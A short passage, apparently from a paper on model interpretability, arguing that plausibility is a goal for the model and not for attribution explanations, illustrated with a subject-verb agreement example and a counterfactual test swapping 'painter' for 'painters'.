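Much of the disagreement comes from treating plausibility as a goal for the explanation. People may reasonably want a model to choose verbs by their subjects and diagnoses by medical evidence, but that is a goal for the model. Tuning an attribution method until it highlights "report" would raise its agreement with people, but the model would still match verbs to the nearest noun. Training the model on sentences where the two nouns differ in number could change which noun it uses, and replacing "painter" with "painters" would show whether the training worked.
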